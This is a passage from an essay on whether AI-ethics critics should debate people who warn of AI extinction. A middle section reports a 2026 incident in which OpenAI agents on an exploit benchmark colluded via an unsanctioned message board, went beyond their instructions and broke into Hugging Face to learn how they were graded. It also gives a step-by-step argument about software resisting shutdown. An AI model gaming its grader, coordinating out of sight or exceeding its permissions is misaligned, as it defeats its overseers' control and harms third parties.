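The passage is more useful as a warning about how organisers choose speakers. If they invite one person who thinks powerful AI will save the world and another who thinks it will destroy it, neither will doubt that powerful AI is coming. A critic who does doubt it has good reason to ask to join as a third speaker.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021) for criticism that repeats a seller's claims and only changes the tone from excited to horrified. His targets included critics who believed social media companies' claims about their power to steer people's behaviour. The charge is fair when a critic's only evidence for what a product can do is the company's publicity. For example, Bender and colleagues say Sam Altman claimed that the Singularity, the point at which machines improve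 themselves too fast for people to follow, has already arrived. Anyone who predicts catastrophe based only on that claim is writing criti-hype.

The charge fails when the evidence comes from someone with nothing to sell. It also applies outside AI safety. An ethics researcher makes the same mistake by accepting a vendor's claim that its software can read job applicants' emotions and then condemning the software as invasive.

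### Assuming a premise without accepting it

Mathematicians routinely assume things they intend to disprove. To show that there is no largest prime number, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction, and nobody thinks they believe the supposition. Robert Stalnaker, the philosopher who did most to develop the idea of common ground, allowed that people can accept something for the purposes of a conversation without believing it.

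So a critic can say, "Suppose a company builds a system that outperforms every scientist. It would still run on machines in buildings with doors and power switches." She has accepted the premise only for that argument. An inattentive listener might remember only the supposition, and a headline writer might report it as an admission. She can reduce this risk by stating her own view of the premise before and after the argument.

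This doesn't help someone who, like Bender, thinks "artificial intelligence" has no clear meaning, because it is hard to suppose something one finds meaningless. But the extinction argument doesn't need the phrase, or any talk of what machines want:

1. Companies build software that issues long sequences of commands, and they keep improving its ability to reach whatever results its training rewarded.
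2. The rewarded results sometimes differ from what the companies had in mind.
3. Sequences that stop people from interrupting the software often reach the rewarded results more reliably.
4. If the software is good enough at this, and somebody has connected it to enough equipment, people may be unable to stop it.
5. If they can't stop it, they may all die.

Every step is still open to dispute, and the fourth is a very large one, but an objection to the word "intelligence" applies to none of them. The new wording also answers Maréchal's complaint that the speakers on Senator Sanders's panel had left people out of the story. In this version somebody has to build the software, choose what to reward and connect the equipment, and a critic can ask who would be careless enough to do that.

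Other presuppositions are about what software can do, and those have to be checked against current systems. In 2020 a critic could reasonably have blocked a question about AI agents that work for days without direction, because none existed. OpenAI ran many such agents in July 2026, so the same objection would now be a mistake. A question about how people will live once they can no longer switch AI off still presupposes something that hasn't happened.

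Only someone taking part in a conversation can block a presupposition. If the critic doesn't take part, the presuppositions enter the common ground unchallenged. Her complaint about framing is therefore usually a poor reason to decline a debate, though it is a good reason to refuse the debate's terms.

Some formats are exceptions because they leave no room to object, such as a survey with a box for a percentage, a round of one-word answers or a letter that people can only sign or ignore. Signing the pause letter wouldn't have corrected it, so the *Stochastic Parrots* team published its own statement. Blocking also takes confidence and standing. A doctoral student who tells a television host that his question is confused may just seem difficult, where a professor might seem rigorous.

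Lewis's paper wasn't about debates on AI, but it contains a better argument for refusing to take part in them. In his example, a man says he knows the cat is in the carton because he can see it there. A sceptic replies that a demon might be deceiving him. Everyone had properly ignored that possibility until the sceptic raised it, but now the man can't so easily say that he knows. Lewis noticed that the range of possibilities people take seriously is much easier to expand than to shrink.

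In the same way, an hour's debate about extinction might make it seem a serious possibility even to people who think the critic won. Unlike the worry about legitimation, this concern doesn't depend on who is speaking. It is a fair reason not to raise extinction at a school assembly about homework and chatbots, but a much weaker reason to refuse an event called "Will AI Kill Us All?", because everyone who bought a ticket already had the possibility in mind.

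### One intrusion, described twice

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who disagree about AI extinction risk then described the incident in very different words, so comparing their accounts can show how much of their disagreement is about wording.

OpenAI had been using a set of puzzles called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each a separate run of a model that can carry out commands, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200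 agents had made contact through an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible puzzles and looked for ways to get a passing mark anyway. About 700 took part in the intrusion, mostly to find information about the software that would mark them.

Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible for the intrusion. The intrusion was therefore more than a story OpenAI told to make its products sound powerful, and people who worry about it aren't simply repeating the company's claims. Booth adds that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences.

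In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published two days after the report, METR investigator Ajeya Cotra (2026) gives her personal view that the incident was far more severe than she had expected. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher at the University of Cambridge, takes the opposite view in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests. He argues that OpenAI's engineers were responsible for what happened, not an emerging machine mind.

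| Question | METR and Cotra | Salvaggio | What the disagreement is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents were there? | About 1,200 "completely separate agents" | One model, run 1,200 times | Words |
| Why did they help each other? | "Peer altruism" | Training had encouraged coordination | Mostly words |
| Which safeguards were off? | Filters against hacking, on one of the two models | All of them | Facts |
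| How many puzzles were impossible? | An estimated 30 to 40 percent | 198 of 898, or 22 percent | Facts |
| How bad was it? | More than halfway to an AI takeover | Worrying, but less frightening than talk of minds makes it sound | Unclear until someone defines the scale |

Both counts of the agents are correct, because Cotra is counting runs and Salvaggio is counting models. There were in fact two models, an internal one that accounted for about 95 percent of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. Salvaggio prefers his description because he thinks runs of one model tend to go wrong together, so a thousand agents may all make the same mistake. METR's figures support him. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly joined in. This isn't reassuring, because it suggests that copies of a model would make poor guards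 for one another. Salvaggio's wording removes the image of a crowd of conspirators, but it still describes a problem that safety researchers would recognise as theirs.

"Altruism" is a label for behavior the investigators observed, in which some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own puzzles so that others could learn how the marking worked. A reader can doubt that software is capable of altruism and still accept that this happened. Futrelle treats another word from the story similarly. He writes that AI agents can't actually feel excitement but can certainly act as though they do, and he remains alarmed.

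A better reason to be careful with the more colourful anecdotes is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, did much of the reading. The investigators used it because they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. METR warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have made the agents seem better coordinated than they were. A critic who dislikes words like "collective" and "sacrifice" could test whether they fit by asking for people to read a random sample of the transcripts from beginning to end.

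Most of the public argument was over the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected it the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." If "rogue" means rebellious or malicious, he may well be right. But he was wrong about the instructions. METR later found that each agent had been told to use only one specified flaw in the target software. In the transcripts that investigators checked for this, agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task but very rarely stopped because of it.

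Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, also dismisses the word "rogue" as an unhelpful way of treating software like a person, but finds aspects of the incidents worrying. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, keeps the word but divides it into four kinds of event. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own test environments. They have not yet escaped completely from their developers' control or infiltrated an organisation from the inside. Moody and Sourbut could agree about which of these events have happened and still disagree about whether to call them "rogue".

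In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) writes of "three consecutive secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI. A reader who finds "civilizations" too grand can reject the word and still accept the fact that agents started communicating again after OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board.

The dispute over safeguards is different, because one side must be wrong. Salvaggio overstates a good point in writing that OpenAI turned off all of the model's safety mechanisms. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop GPT-5.6 Sol from helping with hacking, and METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But METR also found that neither model was "helpful-only", the industry's term for a version trained to comply with any request, so some safety mechanisms remained.

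The figures for impossible puzzles are also inconsistent. Salvaggio's 198 puzzles are the ones no model has ever solved. They should include every impossible puzzle, so the impossible share shouldn't exceed 22 percent, unless some models passed by cheating or by a route the designers hadn't intended. Someone with access to the test could resolve this. Either way, OpenAI gave a large number of agents a task they had no legitimate way to complete.

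Not every factual mistake comes from a framing. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes the attack as an attempt to obtain the answers to the puzzles. Cotra had assumed the same until the investigation showed that the agents could already work out the answers, and that most were looking for ways round the marking.

Salvaggio is mainly concerned with responsibility. In *The System From Nowhere* (2026), he uses the title phrase for a way of talking about AI that leaves out the people who designed it. He fears that a story about rogue agents lets OpenAI blame its own product. *Don't Fear the "Rogue" AI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us on which he was a guest, extends this concern to politics, suggesting that the narrative of all-powerful AI limits people's ability to push for real solutions.

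This is a reasonable fear, but people can worry about what OpenAI's models did and also blame the company, and some have done both. Jackson and Ford, who call the new details scary, report that OpenAI missed several chances to notice the activity, the earliest in late May. According to METR's timeline, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI opened a security investigation and paused some of its tests, and on 7 July it approved a restart. Salvaggio says OpenAI didn't even monitor the agents, but the fuller account is worse for the company, because people there had seen part of the problem and went ahead.

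Cotra's estimate is the part of her post that most needs blocking. She writes that, compared with the misbehaviour known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She doesn't say what the halfway point is or what remains, and the phrase presupposes a single path to takeover. Sourbut's list would make the claim easier to test, because people can at least check whether a system has escaped completely or infiltrated an organisation. The agents at OpenAI could still be stopped. Many of their runs ended abruptly on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

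Salvaggio shows that a critic can reject the framing and still argue about the facts. He read the reports, discussed them on podcasts and offered a rival explanation that other people can check. He writes that OpenAI "left a door open" and that its models ended up hacking another company, but he disputes whether "rogue" is the right word for what they did once they were out. Bender and colleagues misdescribe his essay when they recommend it in the newsletter because it "dispels the idea" that OpenAI had models that escaped containment. An anxious relative who read only that summary would conclude that nothing had got out.

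## Judging whether refusal concedes the argument

Salvaggio read the reports on OpenAI's agents and argued about what they contained. When critics don't do this, safety researchers often say that they have conceded. That can mean any of three things:

1. The critic has no good rebuttal, because she would have given it if she had one.
2. She has broken the rules of argument by declining to defend her view, and therefore loses.
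3. She has left the public with only the other side's case.

A critic can have one of these faults without the others. For example, she may let the public down by not sharing an excellent rebuttal, which is different from not having one.

### Whether the critics have a rebuttal

Häggström comes closest to saying that those who refuse the debate have no good arguments. He concludes that strong arguments against existential risk "are lacking among these AI ethicists", and that the few they offer tend to fail when he examines them. As a typical example, he gives his October 2023 panel debate with the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum. He may well have argued better than she did, but debaters are poor judges of their opponents, and one panel is little evidence about AI ethicists in general.

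Häggström's conclusion covers only ethicists who want less talk of extinction. In the same essay he answers two other sceptics, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, who argue that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out that it is wrong to kill people to make paperclips. He replies that they confuse facts with values, since nothing guarantees that the machine would share our values. His reply is plausible, because a con man can understand honesty without practising it. But Müller and Cannon's argument is still a rebuttal that readers can judge for themselves.

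Other critics have also published their arguments. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI "an extremely unlikely scenario", partly because of the physical limits a superintelligence would have to overcome. When the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement, the philosopher Seth Lazar and two computer scientists replied almost at once with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Narayanan and Howard, 2023), which argued that a "global priority" should be among the most important and urgent problems humanity faces. Someone could accept this objection to the ranking and still think the danger is real.

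Some journalists criticise Bender and Gebru for making a bad argument, rather than for making none. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* allows that calling chatbots autocomplete was "maybe a defensible position" in 2023, but doubts that it still is. Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, dismisses talk of stochastic parrots as sloganeering. The view is ageing, but it bears on whether developers can build very powerful AI. The *Stochastic Parrots* paper has around 8,000 citations, according to Transformer, so even a safety researcher who thinks its argument has failed can't say that its authors kept quiet.

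### How much a refusal should change your mind

A refusal to debate is evidence that a critic has no good rebuttal only if critics without one refuse more often than critics with one. Suppose 100 critics are invited to debate, and 50 of them have a good rebuttal. Of those 50, 30 refuse anyway, perhaps because they hate being on stage or distrust the organiser. Of the other 50, 40 refuse. So 30 of the 70 critics who refused, or 43 percent, have a good rebuttal. If all you learn about a critic is that she refused, your estimate of the chance that she has a good rebuttal should fall from 50 percent to 43 percent, which in this example is too small a drop to treat her refusal as a concession.

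Now suppose people with a good rebuttal are usually keen to use it, so only 10 of them (20 percent) refuse. The same 40 people without one still refuse. Then 10 of the 50 refusers have a good rebuttal, so your estimate should fall to 20 percent.

These rates are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. The starting figure of 50 percent is also arbitrary, and it affects the estimate a good deal. The table shows the estimate for other starting figures, assuming that 80 percent of critics without a good rebuttal refuse to debate.

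| Chance of a good rebuttal before the refusal | After it, if 60% of those with one refuse | After it, if 20% of those with one refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 3% |
| 50% | 43% | 20% |
| 90% | 87% | 69% |

Two people can both reason correctly about a critic's refusal to debate and still reach different conclusions. Someone who already thought the critic had nothing to say will feel confirmed, while an admirer who was 90 percent sure she had a good answer will still think she probably has one.

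The 60 percent case better fits people who say in advance that they refuse such debates on principle, and even that may exaggerate how informative their refusal is. Lipstadt had overwhelming evidence that the Holocaust happened but still turned down the television show. If 95 percent of critics follow a rule like hers whether or not they have a good rebuttal, a refusal is no evidence either way and the estimate stays at 50 percent. The 20 percent case describes someone who enjoys debating, accepts most invitations and declines only when the subject is extinction.

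A critic's stated principle probably explains her refusal if she announced it a year before the invitation, but it explains much less if she announced it the morning after a difficult opponent challenged her. Even an old principle doesn't rule out that she lacks an argument, because people with nothing to say have an extra reason to adopt such a principle.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, gave a reason of this kind for refusing a survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take Grace and colleagues' survey. He declined after reading the questions, explaining that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. His refusal doesn't show that he had no arguments, but it did mean the survey lost a sceptic's answer.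 Its median of 5 percent may be a little higher than it would have been if people like him had filled it in.

Häggström's charge is about a whole group, and a group's refusals are much stronger evidence than one person's if its members decide independently. Suppose ten critics do, at the 60 and 80 percent rates, and all ten refuse. The chance that their field has a good rebuttal then falls from 50 percent to about 5. But people who write papers together and read the same essays against debating don't decide independently. If all ten are following one shared policy, their refusals count for about as much as one. The calculation also requires ten actual refusals, and it is hard to document even one case of an AI ethics scholar turning down a debate on extinction and saying why.

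People can also take silence as reassurance. Krueger (2023) admits to having done so in *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?*, a New Scientist essay also published as *Facing AI extinction*. Before 2012 he already knew the argument that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed from researchers' calm that they had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he concluded that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Earlier waves of hype had disappointed them, so most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and many didn't know the arguments for extinction risk. Safety researchers rely on the same sort of evidence when they take the ethicists' silence as a sign that the ethicists have no rebuttal.

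### The bounty of 2023

The 2023 forum post *Bounty available* offered AI ethicists $20 to $100 each for their missing object-level arguments against "AI notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. The offer was open to members of DAIR, co-authors of *Stochastic Parrots* and, at the poster's discretion, people with similar views. The amount would depend on how well known the claimant was and how clear and persuasive the arguments were. Bender, Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Melanie Mitchell and Émile Torres would each get the full $100 if they met the conditions, even if they persuaded nobody.

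There were four main conditions:

- Claimants had to post their arguments publicly, ideally in the comments under the offer.
- The arguments had to be object-level. The poster had already seen plenty of arguments about the difficulty of prediction, the culture of people who worry about extinction and the framing of the question, and wouldn't pay for more.
- Claimants had to summarise in good faith what they actually believed. Saying that the whole issue is unimportant "because paperclips are shiny" would not count.
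- Anyone who exploited a loophole would get $20, after which the poster would change the rules.

Torres replied by recommending their own book, probably *Human Extinction*, a history of the science and ethics of the subject. It came out that year, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The poster promised to judge the book once a nearby library had a copy, and so had reading to do as well. Torres was also an odd person to ask for a rebuttal, because they think AI could cause human extinction but object to the movement that has formed around preventing it. The poster acknowledged this after a reader complained that the offer gave the wrong impression.

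Other readers objected to the offer itself. One, who linked to an interview with Gebru, said the ethicists' opinions were already fairly well documented. This reader thought the ethicists accept that a system pursuing a badly chosen target could do terrible damage, but see the danger in markets and ownership more than in AI. The reader said they don't engage because they think talk of extinction is an attempt to manipulate them into neglecting their own causes, so it would help to take those causes seriously first. The poster thanked the reader and offered to give $50 to a charity of the reader's choice, since the reader wasn't an eligible ethicist.

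Another complaint was that setting "AI ethicists" against people who don't want everyone to die would needlessly keep ethicists out of alignment research. Someone suggested addressing sceptics in general instead. The poster declined because they had already seen plenty of object-level arguments from other sceptics and wanted to hear from this particular school. So even the person offering the money did not think sceptics as a whole lacked a rebuttal.

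If such an offer drew few replies, that would prove very little. The five named critics may never have seen it, and $100 is not much for a careful answer. Gebru told The Markup that Bender had once spent a whole weekend writing a point-by-point response to a magazine article about language models. If a reply took her 16 hours, the full bounty would have paid her $6.25 an hour. The poster would also accept a link to something already written, which would have taken minutes to send. But a critic who mainly objects that nobody can make useful predictions about superintelligence had nothing eligible to link to, even though that objection is a good reason to distrust anyone's confidence in the five premises.

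A critic's failure to reply is very weak evidence that they lack a good rebuttal if nearly all critics would have ignored the post anyway. For example, if 95 percent of critics with a good rebuttal would have ignored it, and 98 percent of those without one, a failure to reply lowers the estimated chance that the critic has a good rebuttal from 50 percent to 49 percent.

### Whether walking away forfeits the argument

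Yudkowsky (2010), in *Logical Rudeness*, complains about people who disrupt an argument without raising their voices. One of them planned to build human-level AI within five years and saw no need to work on making it safe, believing that all AIs are automatically ethical. When Yudkowsky began to make progress against that claim, the person switched to saying that safe AI was clearly too hard anyway, and later switched back. Others first called his work futile, then retreated to giving it a 10 percent chance of being necessary. He writes of such behaviour, "You said something that was worth arguing with, and then responded by disengaging".

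Yudkowsky calls this rude, but adds that it may not be a logical fallacy. He took the term from the philosopher Peter Suber, who used it for replies to criticism that protect the speaker from having to address it. Suber thought that a rude person may still be right, and that ignoring criticism because the critic is rude is itself rude, according to a LessWrong wiki entry edited by Pw201, Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov. A safety researcher who ignores what a critic said because she walked out is therefore being rude too.

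Each camp also offers explanations of its critics' views that don't answer them. Some ethicists attribute warnings about extinction to greed. Häggström offers three psychological explanations for the ethicists' dismissiveness. They may have told so many *Terminator* jokes that they now believe them. Their politics may make it hard to take in a danger that threatens privileged and marginalised people equally. And safety researchers may have misled them into thinking the danger isn't urgent by talking about people millions of years from now. He labels all this speculation and rightly puts it after his case that the risk is real, because explaining why the ethicists hold their view doesn't show whether it is wrong.

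The Dutch argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst drew up rules for critical discussion. Under these rules, anyone who puts forward a view has to defend it on request, unless she has already defended it successfully against the same person on the same terms. If her defence fails, she has to withdraw the view, but her opponent can't conclude that the opposite is true.

Under these rules, if Bender and Hanna refused to defend their claim that the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin, they would have to stop making it, but their refusal would not make the evidence any stronger.

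A note Yudkowsky added to his post is more useful for judging a refusal. He considers it rude to give a reason that isn't your most important one, because the other person may work to refute it and then find that you haven't changed your mind. An organiser can test a critic's reason by removing the obstacle. If the critic says there is too much to read, the organiser can send her one short article and promise that the debate will stick to it. If she objects to the audience vote, the organiser can drop it. If she raises a new objection each time, the reasons she gave were probably not her most important ones.

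### What the public hears

Krueger asked in his essay "why aren't more experts weighing in?", and New Scientist summarized his view as being that a robust public discussion was "long overdue". He was writing about AI researchers in general, few of whom are ethicists. His complaint is strongest if the absent experts have good rebuttals, because the public loses little by not hearing from experts who have none. A safety researcher therefore shouldn't accuse the same critic of both having no arguments and depriving the public of them.

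By September 2026 far more people were paying attention. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic after millions of people read a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, and learned that leading AI researchers put the odds of catastrophe at 10 percent, 20 percent or more.

Futrelle responded in *The Nation*, a left-wing magazine, under a headline about "AI Risk Deniers" having run out of time. Many of the magazine's readers probably share Gebru's suspicion of technology companies, so the headline is a sign that the charge of refusing to face the argument has spread well beyond AI safety. Futrelle's evidence is a series of incidents he calls a "cockroach summer". After the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four companies, Meta reported one case, and OpenAI confirmed that its agents had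 also hit RubyGems, an important store of software code. The label "denier" fits someone who disputes that these incidents happened, but a person can accept all of them and still doubt that such agents could defeat everybody who tried to stop them.

On the same day, *The Intercept*, another left-wing outlet, published the opposite view. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that presenting a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption makes people overlook data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Gebru appeared on *Democracy Now!* about two weeks later, so the public was hearing more than one side.

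Lennard's complaint would be just as fair if the chance of extinction really were 10 percent, so it can't reassure a reader who has just come across that figure. A frightened reader wants to know why AI systems would fail to take over, or why people could stop them. An article that only changes the subject does little to answer that. If the sceptics are right, they have good reason to answer it, because Schmid and Betsch found that a misleading speaker did the most harm when nobody replied.

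### Motives and trust

When Duran asked why the alarm had grown, Gebru mostly pointed to money. She thinks the companies were "amping up this rhetoric" because OpenAI and Anthropic were about to sell shares to the public and wanted defence contracts. She adds that they are now using the same rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. If the same motive explains both selling and not selling, neither is evidence for it.

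Questioning its proponents' motives to disprove the extinction argument is a fallacy. A life insurance salesman makes money by reminding you that you will die, but what he says is still true. If he also says that your risk of dying this year has doubled and won't show you any figures, you have only his word for it, and his commission is a good reason to be careful.

Much of the alarm in September depended on what insiders said. Coxon wrote that people inside the industry "earnestly" believe AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and his former colleague Hubinger supported him with his estimate of more than 10 percent. Outsiders can't check what Anthropic's staff believe, so it is fair to ask what the two men stood to gain. Coxon had just given up his job, which makes profit an unlikely motive, though a dramatic resignation can make someone famous. Hubinger still worked for a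 company that sells AI. Saying that a product might kill people is an unusual way to advertise it, but Gebru could answer that it makes the product sound very powerful.

None of this is relevant to whether a powerful system would resist correction, which readers can judge without trusting anyone.

Readers should be equally careful when critics ask for trust. Hinton once said that he considered the threat of machines replacing us more serious than bias and discrimination. Häggström points out that when Gebru and Torres quoted this, they cut the last 14 words, in which Hinton said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. Häggström calls the cut malicious, but that is a guess about their motives. The omission is a good reason to check Gebru and Torres's other quotations, though it doesn't make it more likely that machines will replace us.

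### When safety researchers don't answer

Silence is not always a concession, as examples from AI safety show. Most safety papers never mention AI ethics, and nobody concludes that safety researchers have no answer to it. Häggström still thinks the longtermist argument for AI safety is valid, but he is no longer keen to use it in public because it might confuse the people he wants to persuade. He also recalls that safety researchers used to avoid talking about slowing AI down for fear of looking like Luddites. They had arguments but held them back for tactical reasons, and some critics may be doing the same.

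In March 2023 Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who is much less worried about AI risk than Yudkowsky, published a very long list of objections to one of Yudkowsky's interviews. Yudkowsky commented that it was rather long and asked which part was the strongest. That was a reasonable request, and it is just as reasonable for an ethicist to ask the same about *AGI Ruin*.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's *Logical Rudeness*, one reader said they sometimes don't reply because the other person's point is good and they aren't sure what to say next. Another had put off replying because a proper answer would take a lot of effort, or because they weren't certain they were arguing in good faith. So silence is sometimes a concession, even on a forum whose members take pride in changing their minds, but an onlooker usually can't tell when it is.

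Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, describes some more prominent silences. They concern military AI rather than the extinction argument, but they are a good test of whether people apply the same standard to everyone. According to Turner's *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the Pentagon threatened Anthropic in February 2026 because the company wouldn't drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Turner, who then worked at Google DeepMind, was at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris and asked the most famous speakers there to object.

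Bengio told Turner to send an email. Bengio's office later replied that there would be no statement, and gave no reason. Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for more than a decade, called the Pentagon's behaviour an "extortion racket" from the stage and said the association would try to poll its members. The poll never took place and no statement appeared. Turner says the association's interim director gave him a changing list of reasons: it needed more time, it didn't know which principle to cite, joining the news story had pros and cons, it wanted to improve its procedures first and, finally, Anthropic had already made its own statement. Turner warns readers that they can't verify his descriptions of private conversations.

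Russell clearly has arguments against autonomous weapons, since his website highlights more than two hundred talks on the subject. But if Turner's account is accurate, the changing reasons for his silence look very much like the kind Yudkowsky complained about, where answering one only leads to another. The silence may also have affected the outcome. Turner wanted Google DeepMind's staff to hear from people they respected while Google was still negotiating, and about two months later Google signed a military contract without the limits he had asked for.

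Turner is hardest on people who had made a promise. In 2018 DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis and Google's Jeff Dean pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons. After Google signed the contract, Turner saw three honest options for them: explain, renounce the pledge or quit. (Dean left Google in August, but hasn't publicly connected his departure with the contract.) A pledge is a stronger commitment than a remark to a journalist, but the same idea applies to debates about extinction. The more people have already said about the risk, the more explanation they owe for refusing to debate it.

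## Choosing between refusal, rebuttal and other responses

A critic who owes people an explanation for refusing a debate can give it without appearing on stage. When invited, she can decline without comment, decline and publish her reasons, accept on different terms, answer in writing, or work with her opponents on a question they have defined together. Each response addresses only some of the three reasons for refusing (legitimation, the reading burden and the framing).

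| Response | Cost to the critic | Reasons it meets | How it fails | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline without comment | Very little at first | Legitimation, reading | Other people supply a reason for her | They cite her absence as a concession |
| Decline with published reasons | An afternoon, and publicity for the challenger | Reading; framing, if she explains what is wrong with the question | The reasons aren't the real ones | She finds a new reason once the organiser removes the old one |
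| Accept on different terms | Negotiation, preparation and a shared stage | Framing; reading, if both sides agree on a text | The host forgets the terms | The moderator opens with the old question |
| Answer in writing | Days or weeks | Framing; legitimation in part | She answers a view nobody holds, or nobody replies | The reply begins "we never said that" |
| Work with opponents | Months, and suspicion from allies | Framing, reading | The joint wording is too vague to matter | Both sides quote it in support of opposite policies |

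A critic can use a short email to decline a private invitation to debate. This keeps her name off the poster and saves her the preparatory reading, but it doesn't change the organiser's question. If someone later asks in public why she wasn't there and she hasn't given a reason, her opponents will suggest one. She can't quietly decline a challenge made in public.

### Pinker, Alexander and the duel

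The psychologist Steven Pinker turned down a specific debate about AI catastrophe and explained why, which no AI ethics scholar has done on record. He is not an AI ethics scholar himself, so his behaviour is no evidence about theirs. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, challenged him on X on 20 September 2026. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over and kills almost everyone. He said Pinker had spent enough time calling worried people "paranoid and preposterous", and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime", with an audience vote and money bet on the result.

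Six days later, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) compared himself to a duellist who fires into the ground. He called such debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool". In his view they reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and the result depends on who seems dominant and who is in the audience. He had taken part in only one. His side won, but he recalled that Malcolm Gladwell had opened it by calling his hair effeminate. He also asked why the bet should be on an audience's opinion rather than on predictions that anyone can check.

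He objects to the format, which isn't one of the three usual reasons. He clearly wasn't worried about giving Alexander legitimacy, since he praised him warmly in a widely read magazine. An objection to format is also unusually easy to test, because someone with no other objection should be willing to respond in a different format.

On 6 October, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) conceded that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth. He said he had proposed one because he thought Pinker's public writing on AI was dishonourable and wanted to read it back to him on stage, asking "Really?" after each sentence. Pinker had therefore judged the invitation correctly. Alexander also said that many podcasters and debating societies were eager to host the event, and they had every reason to care more about the fight than about the subject.

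Pinker did answer in writing, in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which Quillette published on 23 November. That is good evidence that the reason he gave in September was his real one. But the exchange had taken nine weeks by then, and a reader needed about an hour for Pinker's two pieces alone, including 52 minutes for this one by Quillette's estimate.

Alexander mostly stayed on Pinker's arguments. He announced that he would deal with them first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards. He took the four arguments in order and quoted each in Pinker's own words before replying, which makes it hard to attack a position the other person doesn't hold. He also cited Pinker's statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 about how far language models would improve. This was fair, because a forecaster's record helps readers judge how much to trust the next forecast. He also called Pinker stubborn,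 which added nothing to that evidence.

The quarrel about honour was over whether Pinker had spread personal attacks, such as suggesting that people fear AI because they are male or have unconventional lifestyles. Pinker replied that he had mainly contributed arguments, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Anyone could check his social media posts to see who was right, but the answer would affect the two men's reputations, not anyone's estimate of the danger.

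Pinker used Alexander's taunt, "Really? Really?", as his first heading and opened with the passage of *AI 2027* in which drones kill the survivors of a biological attack. He was entitled to quote it because Alexander was a co-author, but starting with the most lurid page encourages readers to laugh before they have seen an argument. Pinker pointed out that 2027 was about six weeks away, then acknowledged that the authors' median dates had been later. Three of Alexander's co-authors had postponed those dates to between 2030 and 2035 a year before.

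Alexander and Pinker mostly argued about arguments, and Alexander told his readers in advance where he didn't. The tone was also better than that of a stage debate in one important respect, because each man had time to find out what the other had written. But they couldn't stop other people from treating the exchange as a match. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, awarded points to each side in a parody of Rand's voice and took half a point off Pinker for length. The parody also makes a serious complaint, that there was "more evasion than quarrel". Robbins notes that both men think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it.

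Each also wrote mainly for his own readers. Four days after the essay came out, Pinker was the guest on a sceptics' podcast, and *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026) lists no opponent for the episode. An exchange in 2022 set a better precedent. Pinker, Alexander and several others had argued by email about what language models would be able to do. Pinker then wrote up his view and asked whether Alexander or the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would publish it. Aaronson, who disagreed with him, said he would be honoured and put it on his own blog. A critic who declines a debate could likewise ask the challenger to publish her answer wherever he published the challenge, and if he refuses, she might learn something about why he wanted the debate.

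### An answer in print

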